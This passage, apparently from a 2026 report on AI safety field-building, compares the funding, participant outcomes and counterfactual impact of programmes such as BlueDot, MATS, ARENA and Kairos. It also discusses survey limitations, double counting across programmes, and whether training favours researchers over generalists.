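The counts for MATS and BlueDot's course differ by one person. Both programmes were young in 2023, but MATS was much smaller, with roughly 157 alumni by the end of that summer, while the online course offered 342 places in 2022 alone. MATS therefore probably did better for its size, though the ratio would change a lot if a couple of people had answered differently.

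The university groups' lead is too large to be chance, but there are many of them and they had been running for longer. Their category may also include some of BlueDot's influence, since people like Adam took AI Safety Fundamentals through a student group.

Everyone in the survey was already in the field or close to it, so the results leave out people who joined a university group and lost interest. The team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and 60% of respondents named something it was funding. The results are decent evidence that this kind of spending changes careers, but much weaker evidence for choosing one programme over another.

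### The case for meeting in person

Asya suspects that in-person programmes make people seriously consider a career change that they had previously only thought about online, in a rather detached way. She describes this as speculation from anecdotes. In one of the stories she collected, Max met someone at a small retreat who offered him a job teaching at a Redwood bootcamp. He had expected to be in the Bay Area for three days and stayed for six weeks. The job led to an internship and, through someone he met there, a job offer when he graduated.

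Kairos similarly thinks short workshops are the best way to get people who already know about AI safety into full-time work, though it runs workshops and so has an interest in this view. If it is right, an online course may often teach people about AI safety and a later event prompt them to act, which would help justify BlueDot's move into residential programmes.

Workshops are small, though. Kairos planned six between June and November 2026 for about 30 people each, or about 180 in total. BlueDot's courses reach thousands of people a year, so they could do more good overall even if they affect each person much less.

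### What the grants show

The capacity-building team gave away more than $150M in 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, lists a three-year, $25.6M grant to BlueDot. This seems to be the $25M that BlueDot reports raising in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*, a copy of the funder's record, lists ARENA's grant, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists several smaller ones.

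| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | Existing programmes and expansion | $50M | 2 years, announced in 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | General support | $25.6M | 3 years, apparently from 2025 |
| PIBBSS | Summer fellowship | $1.7M | April 2025 |
| ARENA | Technical bootcamp | $1.0M | January 2025 |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Summer fellowship | $350,000 | May 2025 |
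| University of Chicago | Existential risk fellowship | $244,728 | May 2025 |

Grant amounts can change after they are announced. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* put an earlier two-year grant at about $5M, but Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* gives $2.5M, following a change in February 2025. Using the lower figure, the two grants total about $28M, or 40% of the $71M BlueDot has raised. BlueDot doesn't name the donors behind that $71M, so the rest could include more money from Coefficient Giving.

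Grant sizes don't show which programmes a funder prefers, because organisations need different amounts of money. Kairos needs to fund SPAR, university groups, workshops, a residency and a new incubator, while ARENA teaches about 30 people at a time. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger explains that the organisation has historically tried to make each extra dollar do about as much good wherever it goes. If that worked perfectly, an extra dollar would do as much good at ARENA as at Kairos, even though one grant is about 50 times the other. Berger also wants to focus less on such comparisons and more on ambitious goals, which will make it even harder to infer the funder's preferences from its grants.

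Berger singles out MATS for praise in the letter. Coefficient Giving first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and Berger presents the grant as a small early bet that grew into something important. He discloses that his wife now works at MATS. He doesn't mention BlueDot, but the letter also covers malaria vaccines, housing and farm animals, so I wouldn't read much into the omission.

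Good Ventures' entry for the BlueDot grant gives the amount and BlueDot's mission, but no reason for choosing it over another programme. Asya's post comes closer to a comparison. Asya writes that university groups and workshops for young people are still "extremely neglected" relative to what they have achieved, and recommends working at Kairos partly for that reason.

### What happened to the participants

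BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* tries to follow everyone who was offered a place on one course. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, ARENA surveyed the participants in its early 2026 round, and Kairos searched for former participants who now work in the field.

| Programme | Who was counted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 alignment course | All 342 people offered a place | About two years later | 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety |
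| MATS, first four programmes | 72 alumni who replied, 46% of the total | Early to mid 2024 | 78% working on alignment or control |
| ARENA 7.0 | All 29 participants | Last day of the course | 4 in hiring processes, most others applying or planning to |
| Kairos, all programmes | Everyone in its past programme data | 2026 | Around 80 in full-time roles |

The BlueDot and MATS results come from earlier versions of the programmes, and both have changed a great deal since. In 2022, BlueDot had no reliable record of who attended its discussions, so some of the 123 may have barely taken the course. It now tracks attendance and disbands groups when too few people turn up.

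BlueDot estimates that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them, which leaves an increase of 105. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had different plans or none. BlueDot uses them to estimate its counterfactual effect, meaning what would not have happened without the course. It credits the course with "most of" the 20 in the body of its analysis, but with all 20 in the conclusion.

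Even 20 extra people working on AI safety would be a good result for the money. The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 if that figure applies to all 342, so each of the 20 would have cost about £7,500. If the true number were only five, the cost would still be about £30,000 each. ARENA's January 2025 grant works out at around £10,000 per participant, assuming it paid for three rounds of just under 30 people.

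BlueDot's staff used old application forms and a survey to judge who would have entered the field anyway, which is the main weakness of the analysis. They could have checked their judgments against the 108 applicants who didn't get an offer. Those applicants were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would be imperfect. But if a quarter of them had also ended up working on AI safety, the course would look much less important.

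MATS's 78% and BlueDot's 36% aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. BlueDot looked up everybody it had offered a place, while MATS counted only people who answered its survey. If none of the alumni who didn't answer were working on alignment, the MATS figure would also fall to about 36%. That assumption is far too pessimistic, but it shows how much the missing replies could matter.

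The 78% also combines the 49% of respondents who were employed or interning in alignment or control with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research can be valuable, but it isn't always what people want. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

MATS has since reported that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what is known about hiring in the field, is cautious about applying figures like this to other fellowships, because MATS is prestigious and may be unusually good at placing people. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a later survey, which had 123 respondents in the third quarter of 2025. It warns that the survey was voluntary, that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that respondents' views on what MATS did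 for them are subjective.

All of ARENA's participants answered its survey, but it took place on the last day of the course, so it could only ask about skills and plans. Participants' confidence in interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10 over the course, and their confidence in evaluations rose from 4.5 to 7.9. Their confidence that AI safety was the right field rose only from 8.3 to 8.7, since most of them were already convinced. Four participants were in hiring processes, and one of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA. These results are encouraging, but a survey six months later would be more useful to a funder.

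Differences in selection make the percentages even harder to compare. MATS is so selective that many of its fellows could probably have entered the field without it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that when a programme's participants are less committed, fewer may stay in the field, but the programme has more room to change what they do. So BlueDot could have a lower success rate than MATS but a larger counterfactual effect, or the reverse.

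Averages can also miss the most important results. Marius Hobbhahn did MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. One respondent to the MATS survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If so, that one result may matter more than whether the overall figure is 70% or 80%.

### Counting the same people three times

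Suppose three people each take a BlueDot course, do a SPAR project, become a MATS fellow and then get a job in AI safety. BlueDot, SPAR and MATS could each correctly report three successes, but a funder who added these reports together would count nine successes from three people.

Asking each programme for its counterfactual effect doesn't solve this. If Ana, Ben and Chloe needed every step, each programme's counterfactual effect is three people, and the total is still nine. If they could each have skipped any one step, removing a single programme would have changed nothing, so the total is zero, even though removing all three programmes might have left all three people without their jobs. A funder needs to look at combinations of programmes as well as at each one separately.

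The programmes share some participants, though the amount of overlap varies. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 29% of that programme's students had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. Catherine, another person in Asya's collection, went from an Oxford student group to the ERA fellowship and then the GovAI fellowship, and applied to Open Philanthropy when she was graduating. Any of the three could reasonably include her in its results.

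Kairos says that many of its 80 people had been involved only with its own programmes, which would reduce the problem in its case. With several field-building organisations in the US, it is also piloting Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and job applicants, who can see their own records and opt out. Kairos hopes the database will eventually help track what programmes achieve. One record per person would also make double counting much easier to spot.

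### What participants say

Catherine did both the ERA and GovAI fellowships, and found GovAI even more helpful because of the people she met and because she developed her own views. One MATS alumnus who attended in 2023 would rather have attended in 2024, because they had since learned more machine learning at ARENA. For this person, the usual order of a bootcamp followed by a fellowship would have been better. They worried that having already done MATS would make it harder to get in again.

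BlueDot's courses seem most useful for finding out what there is to learn. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* is by a software engineer who had already read about the subject, but who said the course filled in a lot of gaps and provided "a working map" of areas such as threat models and evaluations. The unit on interpretability changed what the engineer was working on. Someone who wanted to build the tools covered in that unit would still need practice, which ARENA focuses on.

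Participants in longer, in-person programmes highly valued the people they met. When ARENA asked its 29 participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 14 mentioned skills and 12 mentioned personal connections. Among MATS alumni, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part or a significant part of the programme, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One ARENA participant doubted that studying remotely would have worked at all.

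The longer programmes also do participants more harm when they go badly. Someone disappointed by a BlueDot course has mostly lost 25 or 30 hours. After MATS, one alumnus felt out of place in the AI safety community and was less involved in it than before. Another thought they would have learned more engineering by staying in an engineering job, and a third said that leaving for MATS had slightly damaged their relationship with their PhD supervisor.

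MATS fellows received $4,800 a month in summer 2023, but 30% of the alumni surveyed said they would have taken part unpaid. Money seems to matter less to fellows than one might expect, though people who couldn't afford to leave their jobs were less likely to become alumni.

*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* argues that some capable candidates who are rejected eventually give up and work in other fields because they need a job. This problem may be getting worse. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to take well over 500 people. That would make it about as hard to get into as ARENA, although it was considerably easier to get into a year ago. Rejection by BlueDot matters less because it now runs courses every month and its readings are open to everyone.

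### Do the programmes favour researchers?

Christopher Clay, who compiled the data on fellows' LinkedIn profiles, argued in 2025 that the training system is built too much around research. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers, and each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. Clay argued that people who get into research fellowships have an advantage when they apply for jobs in management, policy or advocacy, even if research is what they do best, while others who might have been excellent organisers or advocates conclude there is no place for them.

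After finishing a selective programme for school students, Clay spent six months applying for one fellowship after another without success.

Some people who hire for technical organisations disagreed with part of the argument. One would choose a former researcher over an experienced manager, arguing that you can teach a researcher to manage people, but can't easily teach a manager enough about the research to set priorities. This seems right for someone leading a research team, but is less convincing for someone who runs events, raises money or talks to politicians.

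The field has moved towards Clay's view since then. Kairos argued in April 2026 that generalists had become the biggest shortage, and MATS has added its founding and field-building track. ML4Good created a governance version of its camp for much the same reason. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also finds too few programmes for generalists, but adds that openings for generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Plenty of people are interested, so the difficulty is giving them enough knowledge of the field to be useful.

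Clay's criticism applies less to BlueDot's introductory courses, which are not only for future researchers, than to the programmes that come after them. A lawyer who finishes Frontier AI Governance has fewer programmes to move on to than an engineer who finishes Technical AI Safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that governance and policy fellowships train a few hundred people a year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 for technical research.
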